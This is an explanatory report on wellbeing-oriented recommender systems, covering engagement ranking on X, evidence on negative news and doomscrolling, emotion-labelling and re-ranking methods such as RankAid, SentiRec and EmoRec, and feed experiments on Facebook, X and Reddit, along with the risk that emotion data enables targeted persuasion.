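# Recommender systems for emotional wellbeing and the risk that their emotion data is used for targeted persuasion

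## Doomscrolling and the idea of a feed that looks after readers' mood

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond to them. Such systems assemble the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X, and many news sites use them too. Most rank items for engagement, meaning measurable use such as clicks, reading time, shares and comments. These feeds may encourage doomscrolling, a term used since about 2018 for repeatedly consuming distressing online content and finding it hard to stop. In response, some researchers and developers have designed wellbeing feeds, which rank content partly by its expected effect on how the reader feels. Such a feed needs information about the reader's emotions, which is also valuable to anyone who wants to persuade the reader.

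### From candidates to a ranked list

The social network X, formerly Twitter, gives outsiders an unusually good view of the process because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version builds the "For You" timeline. When a user opens it, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that a model of the user's interests suggests. It drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post: the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

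score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

A few multipliers adjust the score, for instance to push down posts from accounts the user does not follow. Optional filters remove spam or gore, and the remaining posts go into the timeline in order, with adverts in between.

The ranking depends almost entirely on the weights, which X does not publish. Every ranking weight in the published code defaults to zero, and the company sets the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer describe a 2023 blog post by Solomon Messing that reported weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In an example with invented probabilities, a picture of a dog has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002, or about 0.15. A report of a violent crime has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01, or 0.29. The crime report ranks higher,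 although the user is five times as likely to like the dog picture.

X released newer code in January 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), it predicts how long a user will stay on a post (dwell time) and how likely they are to mute or block the author or report the post. Muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights, which lower a post's ranking, but these signals depend on the user doing something. A reader who feels steadily worse but keeps reading looks much like a satisfied one in these data.

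### Why distressing news does well

Psychologists often describe feelings on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how intense or activating it is. Fear and anger are unpleasant and high in arousal, sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, and contentment is pleasant and low in arousal.

The best evidence on how positive and negative wording affects clicks comes from Upworthy, an American website that became famous for its headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each one to a random share of visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on an archive of 22,743 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. It analyses the 12,448 that allowed a comparison between headlines, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The researchers counted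 positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

These are relative changes to a low base. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so one more negative word means roughly 142 clicks per 10,000 showings instead of 139. The effect is small, but a ranking system compares many candidates at once, and small differences can decide their order. The competing headlines were for the same story, so the experiments separate the effect of the wording from that of the news itself, though imperfectly. Editors rewrote whole headlines, and a gloomier one could differ in other ways too; the analysis adjusted for length and complexity. The effect appeared even at Upworthy, which marketed itself as a source of positive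 news.

The results for specific emotions were mixed. Sad words raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as the team had predicted. Fearful words lowered clicks, contrary to the prediction, and angry words had no clear effect. Sharing seems to follow a different pattern. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024) describes an analysis of nearly 30 million posts that more than 180 news organisations put on Twitter between 2011 and 2020, in which negative, high-arousal posts were the most likely to go viral. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the patterns differ because people click in private and share in front of others. A score that adds up many kinds of engagement can therefore favour sad stories for their clicks and infuriating ones for their shares. If readers share negative articles more often on social media, as *Negative online news articles are shared more to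 social media* argues, journalists have a reason to write more of them, which may make the articles available to recommend more negative before any ranking begins.

None of this evidence shows directly how a ranking algorithm affects people's feelings. The Upworthy data record what people opened but don't measure how they felt. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the sets together and asked the user about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers), and more sadness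 and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. Readers also felt more anger (0.27), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09) after reading them.

They felt more happiness as well (0.12). The team had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less upset, because it reasoned that platforms keep whatever brings users back, but people were only happier. So engagement ranking, at least on Twitter in early 2023, intensified emotions in general, and anger by far the most. Users rated the ranked tweets only slightly better than the newest ones, and they rated the political tweets among them worse. The study measured reactions to individual tweets at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how months of such a feed affect a person.

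### Doomscrolling and its link with distress

By 2026, enough studies had examined whether people who doomscroll are worse off for their results to be pooled. *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults* (Li and Yin, 2026) covers 44 studies, 21 of which reported correlations that could be combined. It defines doomscrolling as repeatedly viewing negative content and having difficulty stopping. This excludes reading one grim story, which is following the news, and being unable to stop watching dance videos, which may be a problem with social media. Most of the studies measured doomscrolling with a 15-statement questionnaire or its four-statement short form.

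| Outcome | Results pooled | Correlation with doomscrolling | 95% confidence interval | Range to expect in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 12 | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Depression | 6 | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.52 | −0.14 to 0.71 |
| Psychological distress | 5 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.62 | 0.17 to 0.74 |
| Psychological wellbeing | 12 | −0.29 | −0.38 to −0.20 | −0.56 to 0.03 |
| Life satisfaction | 5 | −0.25 | −0.37 to −0.13 | −0.49 to 0.02 |

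A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 12% for anxiety and 26% for distress. These are sizeable figures for psychology, but Li and Yin rated the certainty of all five as very low, the bottom grade on the scale that medical reviewers use. Results varied a good deal between studies, which is why the ranges in the last column are so wide. A new study of depression could plausibly find no link. The figure for distress combines five results. Four are from Türkiye and average 0.46, and the fifth, a correlation of 0.66 from an Italian sample, raises the overall average.

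The larger difficulty is that most of the studies asked people about their scrolling and their state of mind at the same time, so the correlations would look the same if distress came first. There are good reasons to think it sometimes does. People who find uncertainty hard to bear may check the news repeatedly to regain some sense of control, and each alarming item gives them cause to check again. Outside events can also cause both the scrolling and the distress. One of the Turkish studies in the distress pool surveyed survivors of major earthquakes, who had good reason to be distressed and to follow the news.

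A feed can reinforce a reader's low mood by recommending more content that matches it. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19, who brought screenshots of what TikTok and Instagram had recommended to them. One 19-year-old described opening Instagram in a low mood and hesitating over a few videos that matched it, after which "it just spirals". On this account, low mood changes what a person lingers on, and the software counts the lingering as interest and recommends more of the same. Some participants found that material tied to an old difficulty kept coming back after they had moved on. Interviews like these cannot establish how common this loop is, but they suggest that distress can influence what people see as well as result from scrolling.

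Some experimental evidence supports the more familiar direction, in which negative content worsens mood. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites an experiment in which even brief exposure to negative posts about the pandemic lowered positive feeling and optimism. Both directions can hold at once. The balance between them matters to anyone designing a better feed, because changing the content can remove only the distress that the content causes.

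### What a wellbeing feed has to know

The simplest wellbeing feed adds a separately weighted estimate of how an item will change the reader's mood to a ranking score that already includes the chance of a like or reply. Making that estimate requires information about the reader, which can come from three sources.

Readers can tell a feed how they feel or what they want to see. On a small news site launched in April 2025, the reader picks a state such as "Focused" or "Mellow" and the site filters the news to match. Product Hunt's *Moodscroll* (2025) presents the site as a way to skip the doomscroll. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) develops a way for people to describe in advance the feed they want and exclude what upsets them. The Twitter study suggests that asking may work. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like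 them, the top ten carried less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than Twitter's own selection. They also contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, which not everyone would consider an improvement. But asking takes effort, so platforms seldom have many answers to use.

Data on what readers do is far more plentiful. Every pause and click is recorded without extra effort from anyone, and existing feeds already use these records. But the records are ambiguous. The young people whom Winstone and colleagues interviewed had engaged with posts out of curiosity, worry or disagreement, or to support a stranger, and in each case the feed showed them more posts of the same kind.

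The third source is the reader's body. *Affective Recommendation Through Physiological and Multimodal User Modeling* (2026), a research project, argues that most recommender systems track only clicks, views and watch time, and miss how people feel. It proposes adding physiological signals such as heart rate or skin conductance. These can be collected continuously without asking the reader anything, though a racing heart alone does not distinguish dread from delight. Readers also have less control over these signals than over the other two sources, since they can decline to answer a question or learn with practice not to linger on a video, but can do little to control their pulse.

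To put calming articles at the top of a list, a recommender has to estimate how every candidate article will affect the reader, so the bottom of the list becomes a record of what unsettles that person. Reversing the sign of one weight would make the feed agitate the reader instead of soothing them. An advertiser could also use the record to reach readers when they are anxious, and a political campaign could use it to choose which fear to appeal to. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025), which describes a recommender meant to promote emotional wellbeing, acknowledges a risk of unintended emotional manipulation, and deliberate manipulation could use the same data. The separate pieces exist, some as products and some only in research, but no documented case joins them all, from a wellbeing feed with body sensors to persuasion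 that hides its purpose, sponsor or method from the reader.

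## How a feed selects an emotionally varied mix

A wellbeing feed can try to interrupt doomscrolling by showing some hopeful or funny stories to someone who has opened several frightening ones. The software starts with a list of articles from an existing recommender system. It labels the emotion in each article and measures the list's emotional variety, which means how evenly the articles are spread across different emotions. It then re-ranks the list by reordering or filtering it. Labelling and measuring require no data about the reader, but re-ranking can use a great deal.

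### Labelling the emotion in an article

A label such as "joy" can refer to the emotion the words express, the emotion a reader perceives in them, or the emotion the reader then feels. A jubilant report of an election victory expresses joy, and supporters of the losing party will recognise the joy but feel dismay. Sertkan and Neidhardt (2023), in *On the Effect of Incorporating Expressed Emotions in News Articles on Diversity*, warn that emotion-aware recommenders tend not to distinguish these meanings. A wellbeing feed requires a prediction of what the reader will feel, but software that analyses only the text can at best detect the emotion the text expresses.

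The simplest labelling software looks words up in a scored dictionary. One popular program, VADER, combines the scores into a single number from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), which estimates only valence. Identifying specific emotions takes a model trained on examples that people have labelled. Many such models are trained on GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions and a neutral category.

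Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that only 13.6% of the comments in the collection got the same emotion label from everyone who labelled them. They also tested four small language models on 2,000 sentences that people had rated for valence and arousal. The models' valence ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.49 to 0.67, but their arousal ratings only at 0.19 to 0.34. The poor match on arousal is a serious weakness for a wellbeing feed, because arousal separates an infuriating story from a sad one. Three of the four models also applied the labels "disapproval" and "annoyance" more often than people did, and "neutral" less often.

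People agree much better on overall tone. For *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), 444 people rated the language of 588 newspaper articles, with three people rating each one, and their ratings matched closely. Working out what somebody else feels is harder. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) compares how well readers and software models identify what the writer of a social media post felt. Readers scored 0.48 and the models 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So a feed can probably sort pleasant articles from unpleasant ones, but finer labels will often be wrong, whether a person or a program assigns them.

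The labels also show the range of emotions a feed can select from. In *Quantifying Affective Bias in Low-Resource Media* (2025), a language model labelled 300,000 Bengali news headlines, and anger, sadness, disappointment and fear accounted for 50.42% of them. A feed that selected from those headlines at random would be about half negative. In contrast, Sertkan and Neidhardt found that most articles in a large sample of English-language news from MSN News leaned towards neutral, which leaves less emotion to balance.

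### Measuring variety

A common measure of variety is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of the list that carries a given emotion, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all the emotions. If every article carries the same emotion, H is 0. With four emotions, H reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39, when each has a quarter of the list.

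Suppose a list of ten articles contains six that express fear, two that express sadness, one joy and one amusement. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and H is about 1.09. If the software changes the split to three, three, two and two, H rises to about 1.37, close to the maximum.

The formula uses only the share of each emotion, so the score doesn't depend on which emotions are present. Three frightening articles, three infuriating ones, two sad ones and two disgusting ones also give 1.37. A list split 6/2/1/1 scores lower, even if the six articles are joyful. A feed that maximises entropy can therefore be very unpleasant to read.

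One alternative is to give each article a valence score and average the differences between the scores of all pairs. The miserable list would get a result near zero because all its articles are at the negative end, but unfortunately a uniformly cheerful list would too.

Variety can also be relative to what a person has read before. Ten cheerful articles are all alike in mood, but they are a marked change for somebody who reads only crime news. Sertkan, Althammer and colleagues discuss the choice between the two approaches in *Diversifying Sentiments in News Recommendation*. A list with a mix of moods leaves the decision to readers, who may go on clicking only the grim stories. Favouring articles that differ from a reader's history is a stronger nudge, and it may annoy people by showing them things they do not usually want.

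### Trading relevance against variety

Re-ranking has to balance variety against relevance, the existing recommender's estimate of how much the reader will want an article. *Maximal marginal relevance*, a standard method, builds the new list one article at a time, each time adding the candidate that best combines relevance with difference from the articles already chosen. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for comparing such methods, applies it to news with sentiment as one of the differences that count. With entropy as the measure, the score for each candidate would be:

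score = relevance + w × (change in H if the article joins the list)

The weight *w* sets how much relevance the feed will give up for variety. Suppose the list already has two frightening articles and one infuriating one. A third frightening article has a relevance of 0.80 and would lower H by 0.07, while a joyful one has a relevance of 0.60 and would raise H by 0.40. The frightening article scores higher when *w* is 0.2, by 0.79 to 0.68, but the joyful one scores higher when *w* is 0.5, by 0.80 to 0.76. At that higher weight, a disgusting article with a relevance of 0.65 would score 0.85, more than either of them, because it would also raise H by 0.40.

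One solution is to specify the mix instead of maximising variety. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) lets a newspaper's editors set target shares for properties such as sentiment, then assembles a list to match. Its lists were more varied than those of leading neural-network recommenders on measures that included sentiment and mentions of political parties. This approach requires someone to decide how much bad news to include.

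Another way is to score harm and comfort directly. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, object that a varied list can still include material about self-harm, which is dangerous for a person in a suicidal crisis. Their re-ranking method, RankAid, uses this score:

score = relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × comfort

The vulnerability *v* runs from 0 for a stable user to 1 for one in extreme crisis, and α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. A negative result counts as zero. When *v* is 0, the list doesn't change. The team tested the method on films and had a language model rate each film's risk and comfort from its title, genre and synopsis. The thriller *Copycat* got 0.70 for risk and 0.30 for comfort, and *Toy Story* got 0.05 and 0.85. With α and β both at 0.2 and a user in extreme crisis, the score for *Copycat* falls by 0.08 and the score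 for *Toy Story* rises by 0.16.

In the simulation, films the language model had classed as harmful made up 9.2% of the ordinary top ten. RankAid removed them all by the time vulnerability reached 0.56. At full vulnerability, a standard measure of how well the ranking matched users' own film ratings fell by nearly a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call the loss acceptable. The researchers used the language model's ratings both to re-rank the films and to judge the result, which guaranteed some of the success. They also set the vulnerability values by hand, whereas a real feed would have to infer from a person's data that they were in crisis.

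### SentiRec and EmoRec

RankAid corrects a finished ranking. A recommender can also account for emotion earlier, while it is learning to predict clicks. The best-known attempt to do this for variety is *SentiRec* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which used the reading histories of 10,000 MSN News users. Positive and negative articles were almost in balance on the site, but the articles people opened were negative on average, and more negative articles had higher click rates.

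SentiRec uses VADER to score every article and averages the scores of the articles that a user has opened. During training, each candidate article incurs a penalty:

penalty = max(0, user's average × article's score × predicted click score)

For a user with an average sentiment score of −0.4, a crime report that scores −0.8 and has a predicted click score of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.16, the product of the three numbers. A cheerful article makes the product negative, so its penalty is zero. The model learns to keep penalties low while still predicting clicks well. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user had been reading about crime and guns. A conventional recommender suggested a story about a police officer's killer, while SentiRec suggested fashion trends, an actor's love life and after-Christmas deals. SentiRec's selection was more emotionally balanced, but the user might not have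 considered it better news.

SentiRec's penalty can fall on cheerful articles as well as gloomy ones. If a user has mostly read cheerful news, the system promotes gloomier articles. That makes sense if the goal is to give a rounded picture of the world, but it seems ill-suited to protecting the user's mood.

In the original tests, SentiRec predicted clicks slightly better than its rivals, and its suggestions matched users' past sentiment less than a random order did. Sertkan and colleagues tried to reproduce this in 2022. They didn't have the original code or data, so they rebuilt the system and tested it on a different sample from MSN News, with 50,000 users and far fewer clicks per user. This time SentiRec predicted clicks about as well as the recommender it most resembles, and its suggestions matched users' past sentiment about as closely (0.0386 against 0.0390, where lower means more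 contrast). A random order scored 0.0188. The difference in data may explain the failure, but a news site would have little use for a method that works on only one sample.

Sertkan and colleagues also report that SentiRec produced more variety within each list than most of the other systems, but they appear to have misread their own metric. It averages the gaps between articles' sentiment scores, so a larger figure should mean more variety, but they treat smaller figures as better. By this formula, the VADER version of SentiRec produced slightly less varied top-ten lists than any other system tested.

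*Exploring Expressed Emotions for Neural News Recommendation* (Sertkan and Neidhardt, 2022) presents EmoRec, a system that can use specific emotions as well as positive and negative sentiment to recommend news. EmoRec describes each article's meaning and emotions separately. It draws the emotions from the title and abstract, and from what is typical of the article's category and subcategory. It builds a matching pair of descriptions for each user from the articles they have opened, then ranks new articles by how well both descriptions fit. Different versions use a simple positive and negative scheme, the psychologist Paul Ekman's basic emotions, or the full GoEmotions set.

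Adding emotion made EmoRec better at predicting clicks than any of the systems it was compared with, but it also tended to make the recommendations less varied. Both effects arise largely because people have emotional habits in their reading and the model learns them, so it recommends more angry articles to a user who has already read many. Sertkan and Neidhardt warned in their 2023 analysis that this could become an "emotion chamber", in which each round of recommendations reinforces the next.

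The measured drop in variety was small. On the finest emotion scheme, the average distance between articles in the top ten was 0.414 for the GoEmotions version, about 5% less than the 0.435 for a random order. But adding emotion to the Ekman version increased its variety. The test used one week of past clicks, so it could not show whether the effect grows as people respond to the system's recommendations. Recommenders without any emotion labels may pick up the same habits from the text, where nobody can see them. Sertkan and Neidhardt argue that explicit labels are better because a site can then tell readers about the narrowing and correct it.

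The correction can be as simple as a change of sign. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, use this score:

score = relevance + λ × similarity to the articles the user has clicked

A positive λ gives the user more of the same, and a negative λ gives contrast. The researchers applied this method to frames, the angles from which journalists tell a story, such as its economics or its morality. On Danish and Portuguese-language news data, it increased users' exposure to frames they had not clicked on before by up to 50%. The lists also became more varied in sentiment, although the software had no sentiment labels. Dattawad and colleagues describe EmoRec as a system that offers emotional contrast, but in its published results it mostly recommends emotionally similar items.

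### A load that builds up and fades

A doomscrolling reader who goes through ten well-balanced lists in an evening has still read a lot of bad news. *Reducing echo chamber effects* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "allostatic regulator" that keeps a running total. The name comes from allostasis, here a lasting shift in a person's normal mood after repeated stimulation. The regulator draws on a 1970s theory that a pleasurable reaction triggers a slower, opposite low. If the next stimulus arrives before the low has passed, the lows accumulate. In its basic form, the regulator models only the low.

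Each negative article adds a load, which then decays exponentially. The total at time *t* is:

L(t) = Σ I × e^(−λ(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the time at which the reader opened article *i*, *I* is the load that one article adds, and λ is now the rate of decay. The sum covers every negative article opened so far. The half-life, the time a load takes to halve, is ln 2 / λ. The higher the total, the less likely the recommender is to suggest another negative article.

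If each negative article adds a load of 1 and the load decays at a rate of 0.0029 per minute, its half-life is four hours. When someone reads three negative articles ten minutes apart, the load from the first has decayed to 0.94 and the load from the second to 0.97 by the time they open the third, so the total is about 2.9. Eight hours later it has dropped to about 0.7, and negative articles can return. The total never gets much above 1 for a person who reads one negative article a day. It would level off at about 35 for someone who kept reading one every ten minutes, if the regulator did not intervene first. The regulator therefore has little effect on ordinary news reading and acts on binges.

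Henry and colleagues give this rate as 0.0029 per second, which does not fit their stated half-life of four hours. At that rate, a load would halve in about four minutes, and three articles ten minutes apart would add up to only about 1.2. They also report the rates for their film experiment per second in the methods section but per hour in the results. Only the hourly rates make sense, because the simulated viewers watched one film every three days.

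The settings can cover everything from harmless to illegal material. If the decay rate is zero, the load never fades, so a large enough load is effectively a permanent block. If decay is infinitely fast, the load has no effect. Doubling the load per item (I) has about the same long-run effect as halving the decay rate (λ), because the total load from one item over all time is I/λ. Putting the pleasurable reaction back into the model allows short bursts, so a student could watch several videos on a subject before the regulator suggested a break.

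The team tested the regulator on a simple recommender that suggests the films most similar to the last one watched. They arbitrarily chose horror as the genre to regulate. As the load rose, the software lowered horror films' similarity scores, so fewer of them reached the top 20 suggestions. Fifty simulated viewers each watched 50 films, choosing each one at random from the current top 20. The regulator reduced the share of horror films. At strong settings, they disappeared until the load had decayed.

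This shows that the code does what its designers intended. The simulated viewers could watch only what the software suggested, so suggesting less horror was bound to reduce how much they watched. Real people can search for what they want, or leave. Henry and colleagues did not test the regulator on humans, and they call for controlled studies of how people feel with and without it. Nobody has measured the load either. It is an assumption about how bad news accumulates, and it depends only on an article's label and the time, so an evacuation warning would count the same as a celebrity feud.

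The right settings probably differ from person to person. Henry and colleagues suggest estimating them by repeatedly asking people about their mood, or giving users a control for each type of content, though a record of those settings would itself be revealing.

### A recommender that learns to improve moods

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* describes ESMR, a system that learns from experience which videos precede an improvement in mood, whereas the regulator follows a fixed rule. ESMR uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward.

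ESMR's information about a user is all behavioural: time spent scrolling and watching, logins, likes, comments and shares, along with data on the videos. From these it infers one emotion a day. On most days it recommends the video that the user is most likely to watch, as an ordinary feed would. After three or more days in a row of negative or neutral emotion, the learning program takes over. Its reward is:

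R = R(engagement) + α × R(emotion) + β × R(cause)

The engagement part reflects watching and scrolling. The emotion part adds a fixed bonus when the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The last part rewards changes in behaviour that a statistical analysis had linked to better emotions the next day.

The evaluation used 1,000 simulated users and 1,000 simulated videos over 30 days. Compared with a system optimized only for engagement, ESMR cut the average number of negative days from 5.22 to 2.14, and engagement fell by only 2.25%. The share of users who swung repeatedly between intense positive and negative states fell from 57.5% to 0.4%.

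These results are much weaker than they look. The researchers grouped the simulated days by behaviour and gave each group an emotion label. Days with plenty of interaction and steady viewing were labelled "happy", and days with a lot of scrolling but little watching were labelled "stressed". A second model predicted these labels with 98.3% accuracy, but that figure measures only agreement with the researchers' own scheme, because there were no real feelings to check against. The scheme also counts engaged users as happy by definition, so it conflates engagement with satisfaction, as ordinary feeds do.

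The team also tested ESMR without the emotional bonus, and the results changed little. Users had 15.45 negative days instead of 14.98, and they recovered slightly faster, in 7.74 days instead of 7.82. With the full system, users had nearly 15 negative days in this comparison but 2.14 in the other, which is hard to explain unless the two count different things.

### Softening the content instead of selecting it

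A feed could also make each item less intense without changing which items it selects. *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* (Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt, 2026) describes an Android app that does this to Instagram videos as they play. A small neural network computes settings for exposure, colour, contrast, sharpness and blur from a frame, and the app applies them to the whole picture, which makes it look somewhat like a faded photograph. The network was trained using another model's estimates of how arousing an image is, with a penalty for changing the content too much.

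An earlier method needed about 80 seconds per image on the team's hardware and could change a person's apparent age or skin colour. The new one takes about 4 milliseconds on a graphics processor. It is slower on a phone, so the app recalculates the settings only once every 60 frames.

In a user study, participants looked at 12 still images from Instagram influencers. They saw each one unedited, in greyscale (an option that many phones already offer to make the screen less tempting) and at three strengths of the new filter. The analysis covered 54 people, whose average ratings were:

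| Version | Arousal | Pleasantness | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.55 | 6.34 | 3.97 |
| Mild filter | 4.36 | 6.18 | 3.79 |
| Medium filter | 4.34 | 6.12 | 3.71 |
| Strong filter | 4.28 | 6.01 | 3.40 |
| Greyscale | 4.19 | 6.05 | 3.64 |

Every edited version was significantly less arousing than the original, but the effects were small, at 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations for the new filter. The filter did not calm people significantly more or less than greyscale did. People rated its quality higher than greyscale's at the mild setting but lower at the strong setting.

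All the edits also made the images less pleasant. That may suit the app's purpose, which is to help people spend less time online, but a feed meant to make readers feel better would be calming them while reducing their enjoyment. The participants rated single images straight after seeing them, so the study cannot show whether an hour of softened video would change anyone's mood or habits. The filter also works only on pictures, and fading the colours of a frightening headline does not change what it says.

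The same network can make images more arousing, mainly with saturated pinks, if the requested change is positive. Rochi and colleagues warn that a platform could do this to keep users watching, without telling them. Their app runs entirely on the phone, shows when the filter is active and lets only the user switch it on or off.

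## Whether changing the emotional mix makes readers feel better

Researchers have tested most mood-balancing recommenders only on simulated users, so those tests cannot show whether readers feel better. Experiments on real people have tested the idea indirectly, by hiding emotional posts, ranking politically hostile posts lower or rewriting articles in another tone. Some of the researchers did not ask participants how they felt afterwards.

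### Facebook's test of emotional contagion

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether emotions spread through text alone. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. Software labelled a friend's post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list in a standard dictionary. One group of users then saw fewer positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For the control groups, Facebook hid posts at random.

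The researchers counted emotional words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive words. The largest of these effects was only about 0.02 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant because the sample was very large.

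The effect is in the direction a wellbeing feed promises, but it is discouragingly small. The wording of posts is also a poor measure of mood, since someone whose friends sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The experiment is now better known for the dispute over consent than for its results.

### Less hostility on X

Hancock later worked on an experiment that did ask people how they felt. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their "For You" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as contempt for the other party or support for partisan violence, and classed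 the post as hostile if it found at least four.

After three days without changes to the feed, the researchers ran two trials for a week. In one, the software pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Each trial had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

People rated their feelings on sliders from 0 to 100 in small surveys that appeared among the posts. In the 2024 version of the paper, people who saw less hostility rated their anger 5.05 points lower and their sadness 3.68 points lower than the control group did. In the other trial, extra hostility raised anger by 5.13 points and sadness by 4.38. Neither trial changed how calm or excited people felt.

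The day after the experiment ended, participants rated how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media that week, and the groups no longer differed significantly. The placement of the surveys may help to explain this. In the trial that reduced hostility, the control group saw the survey soon after a hostile post, while the other participants saw it at the same position with the hostile post removed. The five-point difference in anger may therefore be mostly a brief reaction to a post the control group had just read.

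The effects on political attitudes lasted longer. In the final survey, people who had seen less hostility felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly in either trial. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the study covered one platform for a short time in a highly polarised election period.

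### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later and much longer test, compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The team chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. They randomly assigned participants to one of the rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds, and analyzed the 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week.

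The table gives effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Polarization here means feeling warmer towards one's own party than towards the other, so a negative figure is an improvement. For wellbeing and user experience, a negative figure means they got worse.

| Ranking | What it changed | Wellbeing | Polarization | User experience |
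|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.006 | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, fearmongering and outrage | 0.003 | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties | 0.013 | −0.020 | −0.064* |
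| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.016 | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.003 | −0.027* | −0.038* |

#### Wellbeing and mental health

The study measured both with one short questionnaire, the World Health Organization's WHO-5, which covers how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active and well rested, and whether daily life has been interesting. No ranking had a significant effect. The combined estimate was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03, so the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit.

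The ranking closest to a wellbeing feed promoted compassion and demoted fearmongering and outrage, and its effect on wellbeing was 0.003. The team also placed a weekly question in people's feeds, which sometimes asked whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. The answers showed no effect either, but the whole experiment collected only 2,297 of them, probably too few to detect a change as small as the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

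Rearranging a feed should affect wellbeing less than removing it, and even removing it has had a small effect. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing rose by only about 0.09 standard deviations. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where it recorded averages of five or six minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so the altered rankings affected only a small part of what they saw. None of the five rankings was designed to improve mood. The null result is strong evidence about these rankings at this level of exposure, but weaker evidence about a feed that is designed to manage emotions and that people use on their phones all day.

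#### Polarization and engagement

Political attitudes changed slightly, although mood did not. The polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, though this change was not significant by itself at the usual threshold. Stray and colleagues compare it with the gap's growth in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change significantly.

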